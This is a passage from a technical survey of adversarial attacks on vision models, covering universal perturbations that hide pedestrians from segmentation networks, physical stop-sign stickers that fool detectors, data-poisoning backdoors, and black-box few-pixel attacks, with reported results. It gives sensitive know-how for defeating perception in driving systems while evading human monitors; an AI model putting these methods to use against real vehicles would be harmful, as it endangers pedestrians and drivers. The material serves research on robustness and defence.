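$$\Xi^{(n+1)} = \text{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\left\{\Xi^{(n)} - \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x J^{\omega}\left(x^{(k)}+\Xi^{(n)},\, y^{(k)}\right)\right)\right\}$$

Ξ is the universal perturbation, x^(k) is the kth training image, y^(k) is its target map, and the step size α is one level. Suppose the gradients at one colour value are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 in three images. The average is 0.1, so the perturbation goes down by one level there, which helps the attack on the first and third images and slightly weakens it on the second. The attack needs no true labels, because the network's predictions supply the targets. Any collection of street photographs would therefore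 work, although more images mean more queries to the network and a greater risk of detection.

A perturbation for an image of 1024 × 512 pixels has about 1.6 million adjustable colour values, enough to fit quirks of the training images that don't recur elsewhere. Metzen and colleagues reduce this overfitting by optimizing a smaller tile and repeating it across the image. The gradient for each tile value is then an average over all the tile's positions and all the images. A tile of 128 × 128 pixels would have 49,152 values and appear 32 times. Their usual tile was 512 × 512 pixels and appeared twice.

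Tiling suits the dynamic target because pedestrians can stand almost anywhere, so the same pattern has to work all over the image. It would make the static target harder to achieve, since that target requires buildings in one place and road in another, and Metzen and colleagues did not use tiling for it.

### Results on Cityscapes

Metzen and colleagues attacked an FCN-8s network with an IoU of 64.8%. They made each perturbation in 60 steps on training images and tested it on the 500 validation images. For the static target, they chose the label map of an arbitrary scene from Mönchengladbach and used all 2,975 training images. For the dynamic target, they used the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians. The table gives the share of pixels where each attack had the intended result, first for training images and then for validation images.

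| ε | Static target matched | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% / 60.9% | 40% / 34% | 95% / 94% |
| 5 | 82.0% / 80.3% | 93% / 81% | 84% / 85% |
| 10 | 92.7% / 91.0% | 100% / 92% | 87% / 86% |
| 20 | 97.2% / 96.3% | 100% / 93% | 89% / 87% |

At ε = 10, the network gave 91% of the pixels in unseen photographs the labels of a different street. Some pixels would match without an attack, because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. The results include no figure for unperturbed images, so it's hard to tell how much of the 60.9% match at ε = 2 is due to the attack, but the rise from there to 96.3% clearly is.

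The dynamic attack overfits more. With ε = 10, it hid all pedestrian pixels in the training images and 92% in new images, and doubling ε raised the latter figure by only one percentage point. Increasing the number of training images from 100 to 1,700 helped. Smaller tiles also hid more pedestrian pixels, but they preserved less of the background. On the training images, the attack hid nearly all pedestrian pixels for every combination of tile size and number of images, so the misses on new images come mostly from overfitting. Overfitting doesn't explain the loss of background, which was about as large on the training images.

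The weight ω trades one aim against the other on the validation images:

| ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no weighting) | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

The background is so large that the attack changes many of its labels even while preserving 86% of them. If pedestrians cover 1% of a 1024 × 512 image, the attack removes about 4,800 pedestrian labels and changes about 73,000 others, or 15 unwanted changes for every wanted one.

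### The cost of not knowing the image

Perturbations computed separately for each image achieved both aims almost perfectly in the same experiments. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the same Mönchengladbach scene as a static target and reports the smallest perturbation found that makes 95% of pixels match it. On an undefended FCN-8, a universal perturbation needed ε = 19.9, which agrees well with the 96.3% that Metzen and colleagues measured at ε = 20. A perturbation made for one image needed only about 2.8.

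The likely reason is that an attacker who knows the image can also weaken its existing features, for instance by softening the edges of a window. A universal perturbation can't cancel edges whose positions vary from image to image, so it has to add patterns of the target scene strong enough to override them. Consistent with this, Metzen and colleagues could recognise the target's layout in the perturbations, which had horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When they gave the network a perturbation alone, it produced nearly the target map.

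The same account explains an odd result of adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training raised the perturbation size needed for a universal attack from 19.9 to 62.5. Training on perturbations shared by several images raised it to 111.7, almost half the brightness range, where the target scene visibly dominates the photograph. But this variant did worse against perturbations made for a single image, which needed a size of 5.9, compared with 11 after ordinary adversarial training. A network can apparently learn to ignore added patterns without learning to cope with weakened ones. All these sizes are upper bounds, and the universal ones come from tests on only 16 images.

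*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) instead trains a second network, called a generator, to output the universal perturbation. On the same target scene and network design, the predicted labels matched the target at 79.5%, 92.1% and 97.2% of pixels for ε = 5, 10 and 20, within about a point of the results from averaging gradients. When the generator took each image as input, the figures rose to 87.0%, 96.3% and 98.2%, so knowing the image helped less as the permitted perturbation size grew.

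Universal perturbations transfer better to new images than to new networks. Metzen and colleagues added theirs, unchanged, to images from CamVid, another collection of street scenes. With the static perturbation, the predicted segmentation still matched 78% of the target. The dynamic one hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. On PSPNet, a different network, the static perturbation still ruined the segmentation, cutting the IoU with the true labels from 75.8% to 8.8%. But it no longer produced the target segmentation, with which the IoU was only 9.5%.

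### Looking normal at both ends

Metzen and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if it doesn't make the people monitoring the system suspicious, at least at a cursory look. The input must therefore look almost unchanged, and the output must look like a sensible segmentation of the scene.

Their universal perturbation largely meets the first condition at ε = 10, where they judge the noise perceptible only on closer inspection. It does less well on the second, since they concede that the segmentations without pedestrians look patchy and would probably arouse suspicion if examined closely. The share of preserved background is an imperfect measure of how suspicious a segmentation looks, because it counts all errors equally. A few thousand wrong labels are easier to overlook along the edges of buildings than in the middle of the road.

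*The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a similar contrast on ICNet, a network built for speed. In its examples, the nearest-label attack removes pedestrians or cars from individual images and leaves the other classes intact. A universal perturbation made with Fast Feature Fool also removes pedestrians and cars, but the segmentation maps no longer look realistic. Fast Feature Fool needs no training images because it disturbs the network's internal features.

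Universality is also a first step towards physical attacks, where the attacker has to place the perturbation before knowing what the camera will see. But the attacker still needs control over the digital image, because the noise covers the whole frame, including the sky, and changes each colour value by a precise amount. Metzen and colleagues left the remaining requirements to future work and noted that nobody had yet presented a practical attack on a driving or surveillance system. Later researchers turned to patches, which cover only part of the scene. *OmniPatch* (2026), for instance, proposes a universal patch intended to work on both transformers and convolutional networks.

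### Hiding, inserting and moving objects

Chen and colleagues extended the dynamic target from hiding people to inserting and moving them. They trained a generator that takes an image and outputs a perturbation of at most 10 levels, so the attack needs no gradient steps after training. The generator shares its features with a branch trained for ordinary segmentation, on the theory that both tasks need the same spatial information. Without that branch, the share of people hidden on Cityscapes fell from 74.71% to 62.87%.

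The table shows the share of targeted pixels that the attack changed as planned, followed by the share of other pixels that kept their labels:

| Attack on an FCN | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide people | 74.71% / 91.40% | 66.56% / 97.09% | 68.39% / 96.41% |
| Insert people | 91.27% / 92.76% | 68.69% / 92.46% | 78.67% / 88.62% |
| Move people | 67.73% / 88.74% | 66.54% / 90.58% | 56.07% / 85.42% |

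Inserting people was easier than hiding them on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a hidden person has to blend into the surroundings and an inserted one doesn't. Their hiding attack is weaker than that of Fischer and colleagues, who hid over 85% of person pixels, but the two groups attacked different classes and may have counted success differently. The size of the generator also matters, as Chen and colleagues report a success rate above 96% with a generator about 50 times as large, nearly twice the size of the network under attack.

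Chen and colleagues filled the gaps by giving each hidden pixel the network's second most likely label instead of its nearest neighbour's, because searching for neighbours took too long. This should also make the attack easier, since that label's score is already the closest to the top label's. But they hide both pedestrians and riders, and the second most likely label for a rider may well be "person". The target map would then still show someone, and they don't mention excluding such cases.

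An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also cause selective errors through a backdoor attack, in which the network behaves normally until a trigger appears in the image. *ConSeg* (2025) describes an attacker who uploads poisoned images and labels to the internet and waits for someone to train on them. The trained network then labels a victim class as a chosen target class whenever the trigger is present. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) narrows the effect to selected objects or conditions, so that the rest of the class keeps its labels. Unlike these attacks, a perturbation attack on a finished network does not require access to the training process.

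### Models that segment whatever the user names

Current segmentation models no longer have a fixed list of classes. SAM3, the latest in the Segment Anything series, takes a short phrase such as "yellow bus" and outlines every matching object. For each candidate object, it multiplies the probability that the candidate matches the phrase by the probability that the concept appears in the image. If these are 0.9 and 0.95, the product is 0.86, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the second probability to 0.5, the product falls to 0.45 and SAM3 discards the candidate, even though its outline is still correct.

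Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, made a universal perturbation of at most 8/255 from just 100 training images. Across five datasets, it lowered SAM3's mask average precision, a score for how completely and accurately the model finds objects, from 59.43 to 18.73. An attack designed for the previous model, SAM2, and adapted to SAM3 lowered it only to 56.82.

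Targeting only the probability that the concept is present hardly worked, leaving a score of 57.34. This is surprising, because lowering that probability far enough would reject every candidate. Targeting the product worked best. Still, the parts designed for SAM3 may matter less than disturbing general image features. Removing the feature term weakened the attack more than removing any other part, and GRAT, an older attack that Wang and colleagues adapted, came within about three points, at 21.76.

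Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, report even greater damage. Their perturbation has to work whether the user names an object, clicks on it or draws a box around it, so they optimize it against the prompts that are hardest to defeat. With text prompts, it cut the average mIoU of SAM3 and two variants from 78.42% to 3.96% on images and from 70.24% to 4.61% on video. These tests used SA-CO, which also supplied the training images. With box prompts on videos from another collection, mIoU fell from 77.88% to 37.27%. The object may be harder to hide in this case because the box gives the model its location.

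Hiding an object from such a model can be very hard to notice, because the model would also return an empty answer to "pedestrian" if the street were empty. But unlike the dynamic target of 2017, which removes the pedestrians and keeps the cars, both perturbations suppress whatever the user asks for, so a monitor who also asked for "road" or "car" would soon notice.

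## Attacking object detectors

A segmentation network labels a fixed grid of pixels, but an object detector must also locate the objects. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. An attack can therefore make it miss an object, mislabel one, or detect one that isn't there. In a driving system, the detector might miss a stop sign, label it as a person, or report one on a blank wall.

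### How a detector finds objects

Faster R-CNN, the main target of the early attacks, is a two-stage detector. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional encoder turns the image into features.
2. A region proposal network uses the features to propose boxes that may contain an object of any kind.
3. Non-maximum suppression removes near-duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, drops every box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.
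4. A classifier gives each surviving proposal an object class or the label "background", and a second output adjusts the edges of the box.
5. Another round of suppression removes overlapping boxes that have the same label.

The overlap of two boxes is their IoU, computed from areas instead of pixel labels.

One-stage detectors skip the separate proposals. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains that YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. Every box has a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. YOLO v2 discards a box if the product of its confidence and its highest class probability is too low, so an attacker can hide an object by lowering either number. Transformer detectors such as DETR use attention to predict a set of boxes directly.

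The standard score is mean average precision, or mAP. For one class, the evaluator ranks all the boxes in the test set by confidence. A box is correct if its IoU with a true object of that class is at least 0.5 and no higher-ranked box has already matched that object. Precision at a given rank is the share of boxes down to that rank that are correct. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the correct boxes, with a zero for every object that the detector never finds, and mAP averages this over the classes. (Benchmarks smooth the precision values in slightly different ways.)

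Suppose a test set contains two dogs and the detector finds both, for an average precision of 1. If an attack hides one dog, the score falls to 0.5. If it turns one into a cat, the dog score also falls to 0.5, and the cat class gains a false box. If it invents a third dog with a higher confidence than the real ones, the precision at the two real dogs is 1/2 and 2/3, and the score is 0.58. But if the invented dog has a lower confidence than both real ones, the score stays at 1. A detector can therefore keep a high mAP while reporting invented objects, which is a serious problem if a car brakes for them.

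### Too many boxes, and boxes that move

Any two opposite corners define a box, so an image with K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes. A photograph of 500 × 375 pixels needs 187,500 labels for segmentation but has about 8.8 billion possible boxes. A detector classifies only a few hundred of these, called proposals, but it chooses them based on the image, which is a harder problem for an attacker than the number of possible boxes. An attack can make the detector misclassify all 300 proposals for the original photograph and still fail, because the perturbed photograph can produce different proposals that the detector classifies correctly.

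Xie and colleagues addressed this problem by running DAG, their segmentation attack, on many more proposals. They raised the IoU threshold for suppression in the region proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Two boxes 100 pixels wide have an IoU of 0.70 when one is shifted 18 pixels sideways from the other, and 0.90 when it is shifted 5 pixels. The higher threshold therefore keeps boxes that differ by only a few pixels, so a new proposal is likely to lie very close to one on which the attack has already succeeded. Xie and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger as they raised the threshold.

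The attack targeted only proposals that overlapped a true object at least slightly (an IoU above 0.1) and scored above 0.1 for that object's class. It therefore aimed to make the detector miss or mislabel objects, not to create false detections on empty background.

Xie and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with two encoders, ZFNet and VGG16, on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. For each encoder, they used two publicly available versions, one trained on the 2007 images alone and the other on the 2007 and 2012 images.

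| Encoder and training images | mAP without attack | mAP under DAG | mAP with shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07% | 1.95% | 60.94% |
| VGG16, 2007 | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |
| VGG16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07% | 3.36% | 71.97% |

As in segmentation, the damage nearly disappears when the same changes are shuffled. The scores don't distinguish missed objects from mislabelled ones.

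Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks because they have many more potential targets, but their figures are mixed. Attacking the ZFNet detector took 47 iterations on average, compared with 32 for the AlexNet segmentation network. But attacking the VGG detector took only 41, compared with 54 for the VGG segmentation network, and the perturbations were about half as large (0.0015 compared with 0.0029). The number of possible boxes evidently matters less than the number of proposals the attack has to change.

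### Transfer between detectors and between tasks

A perturbation made on one detector has little effect on a detector with a different encoder. A perturbation made on one ZFNet detector cut the mAP of the other ZFNet version from 61.07% to 22.15%, but it cut the VGG detector's mAP only from 69.14% to 66.01%.

To compare this with transfer between tasks, Xie and colleagues tested detectors and segmentation networks on the same 687 images. The table gives mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmentation networks.

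| Perturbation made on | ZFNet detector | VGG detector | AlexNet segmentation | VGG segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.83% | 68.88% | 35.73% | 54.87% |
| ZFNet detector | 5.14% | 66.63% | 31.74% | 51.94% |
| VGG detector | 54.96% | 7.17% | 34.53% | 43.06% |
| AlexNet segmentation | 55.61% | 68.62% | 4.04% | 54.08% |
| VGG segmentation | 55.24% | 56.33% | 33.99% | 4.10% |

The perturbation from the VGG detector lowered the VGG segmentation network's score by about 12 points but the ZFNet detector's by less than 2. A shared encoder therefore helped transfer more than a shared task did. Even so, 12 points is a small fraction of the drop each perturbation caused in the network it was made for.

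*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds the same pattern in newer models. Its perturbations transfer between networks for detection and for instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, if their architectures are similar. They also transfer between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 encoders, but less clearly between a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet encoder and one with a transformer encoder.

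An attacker who doesn't know the target's encoder can add together perturbations from several networks. Xie and colleagues tried this on R-FCN, another two-stage detector, with a ResNet-101 encoder that none of their four source networks used. Each perturbation alone lowered its mAP from 80.20% to between 73.86% and 77.09%, and all four added together lowered it to 64.52%. The combined drop of 15.7 points is less than the sum of the separate drops, 19.4 points.

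This test used only 110 images, which is very few for a score averaged over 20 classes. The sum is also larger than the perturbations it combines, at 0.0040 compared with less than 0.0030 for each. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because shuffled sums of two perturbations did almost no damage in a related test. But Xie and colleagues did not test a single perturbation enlarged to the size of the sum, so part of the gain may come from the larger size rather than from combining different perturbations.

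### Stop signs and moving cameras

All these attacks change the digital image after the camera has recorded it. An attacker on the street can only change the object and cannot control the distance, angle or light. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this lack of control defeats the attack. A sign might fool the detector at one distance, but an approaching car's camera records it from many, and a majority vote over the video frames would recover the right answer.

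To test this, they used three existing attacks on YOLO to make adversarial versions of 100 cropped photographs of stop signs. They printed these versions on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO detected a stop sign.

| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterated gradient sign method | 29% | 27% |
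| L-BFGS, the method of Szegedy and colleagues | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the attacked signs as often as the unmodified ones. But it missed 72% of the unmodified signs at that distance, so the test could show only a limited effect. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In the clearest case, it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames.

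The attacks were also poorly suited to the task. They pushed YOLO's entire output towards zero, including the coordinates of boxes unrelated to the sign, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge wasted effort. More importantly, each attack used only a single view of the sign. The experiments therefore show that a perturbation made for one view often fails in others, but they leave open whether an attacker could design one that works across many views, a question Lu and colleagues also raised.

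Evtimov and colleagues made stop signs that fooled a classifier from various distances and angles. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the images and videos of these signs, and both detectors found them about as well as real ones. They gave no detection counts because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

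The proposed explanation is that the classifier had easier inputs, because Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each image closely around the sign and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes most of the variation in distance and position. A detector has to find its own box around the sign, and that box is seldom exact, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. The detector may also use the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

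### Signs designed for many views

Such examples followed within two months. In December 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that stickers on a stop sign could fool YOLO and, to some extent, Faster R-CNN.

In the same month, three of the four sceptics published their own successful attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimized one pattern over frames from 12 videos of stop signs to minimize Faster R-CNN's average score for "stop sign". When they digitally inserted their three patterns into video frames, the detector found 1 of 110 signs, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40.

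Printed signs were much less effective. Faster R-CNN still detected signs with the first two patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for an ordinary sign nearby. Only the third pattern, which had the most extreme colours, clearly reduced detection, to 37% compared with 74% for the ordinary sign. The true effects may be larger, because the attacked signs were 30 inches wide and the ordinary ones only 20. Small stickers mostly failed even in digital tests. Lu and colleagues concluded that box prediction is a natural defence, since every pattern that worked across views needed large changes.

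Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, gave the most direct answer to the argument about moving cameras. They used a technique called expectation over transformation, which places the sign on random backgrounds at random sizes, positions and rotations during the optimization and minimizes the average loss:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{b,\,t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\big(M_t(b, x'),\, y'\big)\right] + c\,\|x' - x\|_2^2$$

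Here x is the original sign, x′ is the attacked one, and M_t(b, x′) is the image with the attacked sign on background b after transformation t. L_i is the classification loss for the ith of m proposals, y′ is the target class, and c sets the penalty for visible changes. The attack reruns the region proposal network at every step, so it follows the boxes as they move. Xie and colleagues had instead covered the likely positions in advance. Chen and colleagues changed only the red part of the sign and left the white lettering intact so people could still read it.

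They then drove towards each printed sign from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a real stop sign beside it as a control. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame.

| Intended error | Frames | Detected as stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

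Voting across these frames would not recover the stop sign. Two of the signs were designed to be detected as a particular wrong object, but in all three videos the detector most often missed the sign altogether. The signs were conspicuous, and Chen and colleagues expect that people would probably notice the changes but not be fooled by them. The attack also transferred poorly to other detectors. In 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted sign, six of seven other detectors found a stop sign every time, and the seventh found it in 12.

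Eykholt and colleagues attacked YOLO v2 with a similar method in their full 2018 paper. The attack minimizes the highest stop-sign probability in any box of any grid cell, so it always targets the box most likely to reveal the sign. The loss also penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, because fine patterns blur at a distance. They tested a full-sized poster and a pair of rectangular stickers in videos that began 30 feet from the sign. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

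| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

A majority vote across frames would miss the sign with YOLO v2, the detector the attack was designed for, but detect it with Faster R-CNN outdoors. These rates are harder to interpret than those from the drive-by tests because Eykholt and colleagues report no results for an unmodified sign as a control. They also discarded Faster R-CNN detections below 80% confidence, which makes a miss more likely than Chen and colleagues' 30% threshold does.

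Eykholt and colleagues also made a sticker that causes a detector to report objects that aren't there. The attack first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, then the probability that the object is a stop sign. With several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

The sceptics were right about the signs that existed in mid-2017, but a moving camera does not protect a detector in general, because an attacker can include the movement in the optimization. Combining frames still makes the attack harder. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) finds this for driving systems that track objects over time, though carefully made examples still succeed. None of the stop-sign experiments tested a complete driving system, which might also use maps or other sensors.

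### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The detectors in these experiments are now mostly of historical interest, and their scores are hard to compare with recent ones. Newer tests mostly use COCO, a collection with 80 object classes, and average mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. This requires much more accurate boxes, so a detector that scores 45 on COCO can be better than one that scores 70 on PASCAL VOC.

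The broadest comparison is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 61 detectors. It attacks them with projected gradient descent and a closely related method, each for up to 20 steps, and records the lower of the two scores. Detectors with transformer encoders did only marginally better than those with convolutional encoders. A few models, including the one-stage detector RTMDet and the transformer detectors DINO and DDQ-DETR, combined high accuracy with relatively good robustness, but only when they used large encoders.

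The paper first describes a weak positive correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness across all the detectors, then concludes that there is no correlation. Either way, a more accurate detector is not reliably more robust. The paper also lists MM Grounding DINO among the robust exceptions, although it states elsewhere that limited computing resources prevented attacks on that model.

These results probably overstate robustness. The benchmark uses general-purpose attacks to treat all architectures alike, and the paper concedes that these may overlook weaknesses specific to detection. The rankings could also change if an attack designed for one family of detectors exploits a weakness that the general attacks miss.

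*Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacks transformer detectors by directly disturbing the attention in the encoder, with a dense perturbation too small to notice. Attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformer detectors, which could make transformer detectors look safer than they are. The paper also points out that some existing attacks work only on global dot-product attention and don't carry over to the deformable attention of newer detectors. Withstanding those attacks is therefore weak evidence that a newer detector is robust.

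*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests recent one-stage detectors against patches made for image classifiers, combined with natural noise. Together, they lower mAP on COCO from 36.69 to 15.87 for YOLOv8 and from 45.66 to 25.54 for YOLOv11. Much of the drop may come from the noise, since on Faster R-CNN the patches alone lower mAP only from 36.88 to 33.62, while patches and noise together lower it to 20.89. The comparison has no result for noise alone, so it can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show how well these detectors would withstand patches designed for them.

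Adversarial training helps mainly against patches that resemble the training examples. In *AdROD* (2026), which tests detectors for driving, a model trained on patches for people did noticeably worse when both the object class and the type of patch changed. The paper's own defence, which uses a second network to adjust the detector's weights, kept more of its accuracy when the patches changed.

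## Few changed pixels against segmentation and detection

Changing one pixel can flip a classifier's single label. A segmentation map of a street scene has half a million labels, so the effect of changing a few pixels depends first on how far their influence spreads across the image.

### How many labels one pixel can reach

Suppose each label depends only on a window of 101 × 101 pixels centred on it. Changing one pixel can then affect only the labels within 50 pixels of it in each direction. That is at most 101 × 101 = 10,201 labels, or about 1.9% of a 1024 × 512 image. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) calls these labels the pixel's projective field, the counterpart of the receptive field.

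With windows r pixels wide, k changed pixels can affect at most

$$\min(HW,\; k\,r^2)$$

labels in an image of H × W pixels. Because the windows are square, 66 pixels on an 11 × 6 grid are enough to reach every label in the example, and no smaller number is. That is about 0.013% of the image. The bound also loosens quickly as the window grows. With a receptive field 404 pixels across, as in one of Long and colleagues' networks, one pixel can reach about 31% of the labels.

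Some networks have no such bound because they use global pooling, which averages features over the whole image and feeds the result back to every position, or attention, which connects every position to every other. In these networks, one pixel can influence all 524,288 labels.

The bound proves that no colour of the changed pixel can flip a label outside the window. It doesn't determine whether a label inside will flip, because that happens only if the label's margin drops below zero. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence within the receptive field approaches a Gaussian shape and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. If the influence in the example had a standard deviation of 15 pixels, about 980 of the 10,201 labels would receive at least half of the peak effect. Average pooling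 also dilutes a change. If a pixel alters the features at one of 8,192 positions, the average moves by 1/8,192 of that alteration.

A bound on how many labels one pixel can change doesn't limit the harm much either. All the pedestrians in a street scene may fit within 10,201 labels, so one pixel could in principle erase them from the segmentation map while leaving 98% of it unchanged.

### Changing one region to alter another

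Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested how far influence reaches in practice. Their attack changes one part of the image to alter the labels in another. A perturbation mask M marks the pixels that the attacker may change, and a fooling mask F marks the labels to alter. The two masks don't overlap. The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(y^t_j,\, f(x+M\odot\delta)_j\big) + \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y^{pred}_j,\, f(x+M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

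where J is the cross-entropy loss, y^t the target labels, y^pred the network's original labels, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first sum pushes the chosen labels towards their targets, and the second keeps the rest of the map unchanged.

In the main experiment, Nakka and Salzmann tried to make the network label vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background class by changing only static regions such as road and buildings. They used 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the area. They then allowed changes only at least a set distance away from any moving object. The table shows the share of targeted pixels that took the intended label under projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit.

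| Network | Any static pixel | At least 50 pixels away | At least 100 | At least 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN (dilated convolutions) | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet (attention) | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet (pooling at several scales) | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet (attention) | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The values of 90% reflect the stopping rule, since the attack ended once it had changed the labels of 90% of the targeted pixels. More than 98% of the other pixels kept their labels.

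In Nakka and Salzmann's experiment, how a network uses context predicts its sensitivity to these attacks better than its accuracy does. They conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive, but DRN was easier to attack from a distance than the FCN despite its lower clean mIoU (64% against 66%). DANet was also easier to attack from a distance than the FCN, though its clean mIoU was only slightly higher, at 67%. The measured effect of distance is also somewhat inflated, because a larger minimum distance leaves fewer pixels to change.

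Most of these attacks change a large part of the image. To find smaller regions, Nakka and Salzmann divided the static area into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels and penalized the Euclidean length of the change in each block, which drives the change in whole blocks to zero. They kept the blocks with the largest changes and optimized again. When the attack could change only 5% of the static area, at most about three blocks, it still gave 44% of the targeted pixels their intended label in PSANet, 21% in PSPNet and DANet, and 1% in the FCN.

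Detectors also use context. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, designed patches that touch no object of interest but stop YOLO from detecting a chosen class. Limiting the detector's use of context during training made it more robust.

Pooling dilutes a small change, but attention can give it most of the weight. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked DETR with a patch that draws the attention of all positions to itself, so that the detector misses the remaining objects. Attention weights come from a softmax over similarity scores. If 999 positions score 0 and the patch raises one position's score to 10, that position gets about 96% of the weight. A plain average over the same 1,000 positions would give it 0.1%.

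### RFPAR: remembering and forgetting

An attacker without gradients has to find useful pixels by querying the model. Song, Ko and Jung (2025), in *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to guide the search. Their Remember and Forget Pixel Attack, or RFPAR, works on classifiers and detectors:

1. A small convolutional network, the agent, looks at the image and proposes positions and colours for a few pixels. Each colour channel becomes either 0 or the maximum.
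2. The attack queries the model with the changed image and computes a reward.
3. The agent learns from the reward, and a memory keeps the best image so far.
4. When the best reward has stopped improving by more than 5% for a set number of rounds, the attack resets the agent and the memory. The best image becomes the new starting image, and the agent adds further pixels to it.

The reset is the "forgetting", which keeps the agent from repeating a pattern that no longer helps. In ablation tests, the memory raised the success rate considerably, while the reset helped only in combination with the memory.

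For a detector, the reward is the total drop in confidence plus the number of objects removed, where an object counts as detected if its confidence exceeds 0.5. If a change lowers one object's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 and another's from 0.6 to 0.4, the second object is removed and the reward is 0.1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.3.

RFPAR fooled six ImageNet classifiers on 64.1% to 95.3% of 1,000 correctly classified images, using 442 to 613 queries on average. A vision transformer was the hardest to fool. The perturbations had 138 to 213 non-zero entries on average. Song, Ko and Jung appear to count colour values rather than pixels, because their version of the one-pixel attack always has 15 entries, which matches five pixels with three colour channels each. If so, RFPAR changed about 46 to 71 pixels on average. The 15-entry attack fooled the classifiers on only 8.1% to 14.2% of images, though with far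 fewer queries than Su and colleagues allowed.

Attacking detectors required changing more pixels. The table shows results on COCO for YOLOv8 and for DDQ, a transformer detector. The smaller and larger settings differ in how many pixels the agent adds per round.

| Detector and setting | Objects removed | mAP | Entries changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, no attack | – | 39.8 | – | – |
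| YOLOv8, smaller | 65% | 21.8 | 521 | 1,403 |
| YOLOv8, larger | 91% | 11.1 | 2,043 | 1,254 |
| DDQ, no attack | – | 37.6 | – | – |
| DDQ, smaller | 60% | 12.5 | 391 | 1,450 |
| DDQ, larger | 83% | 5.4 | 1,780 | 1,528 |

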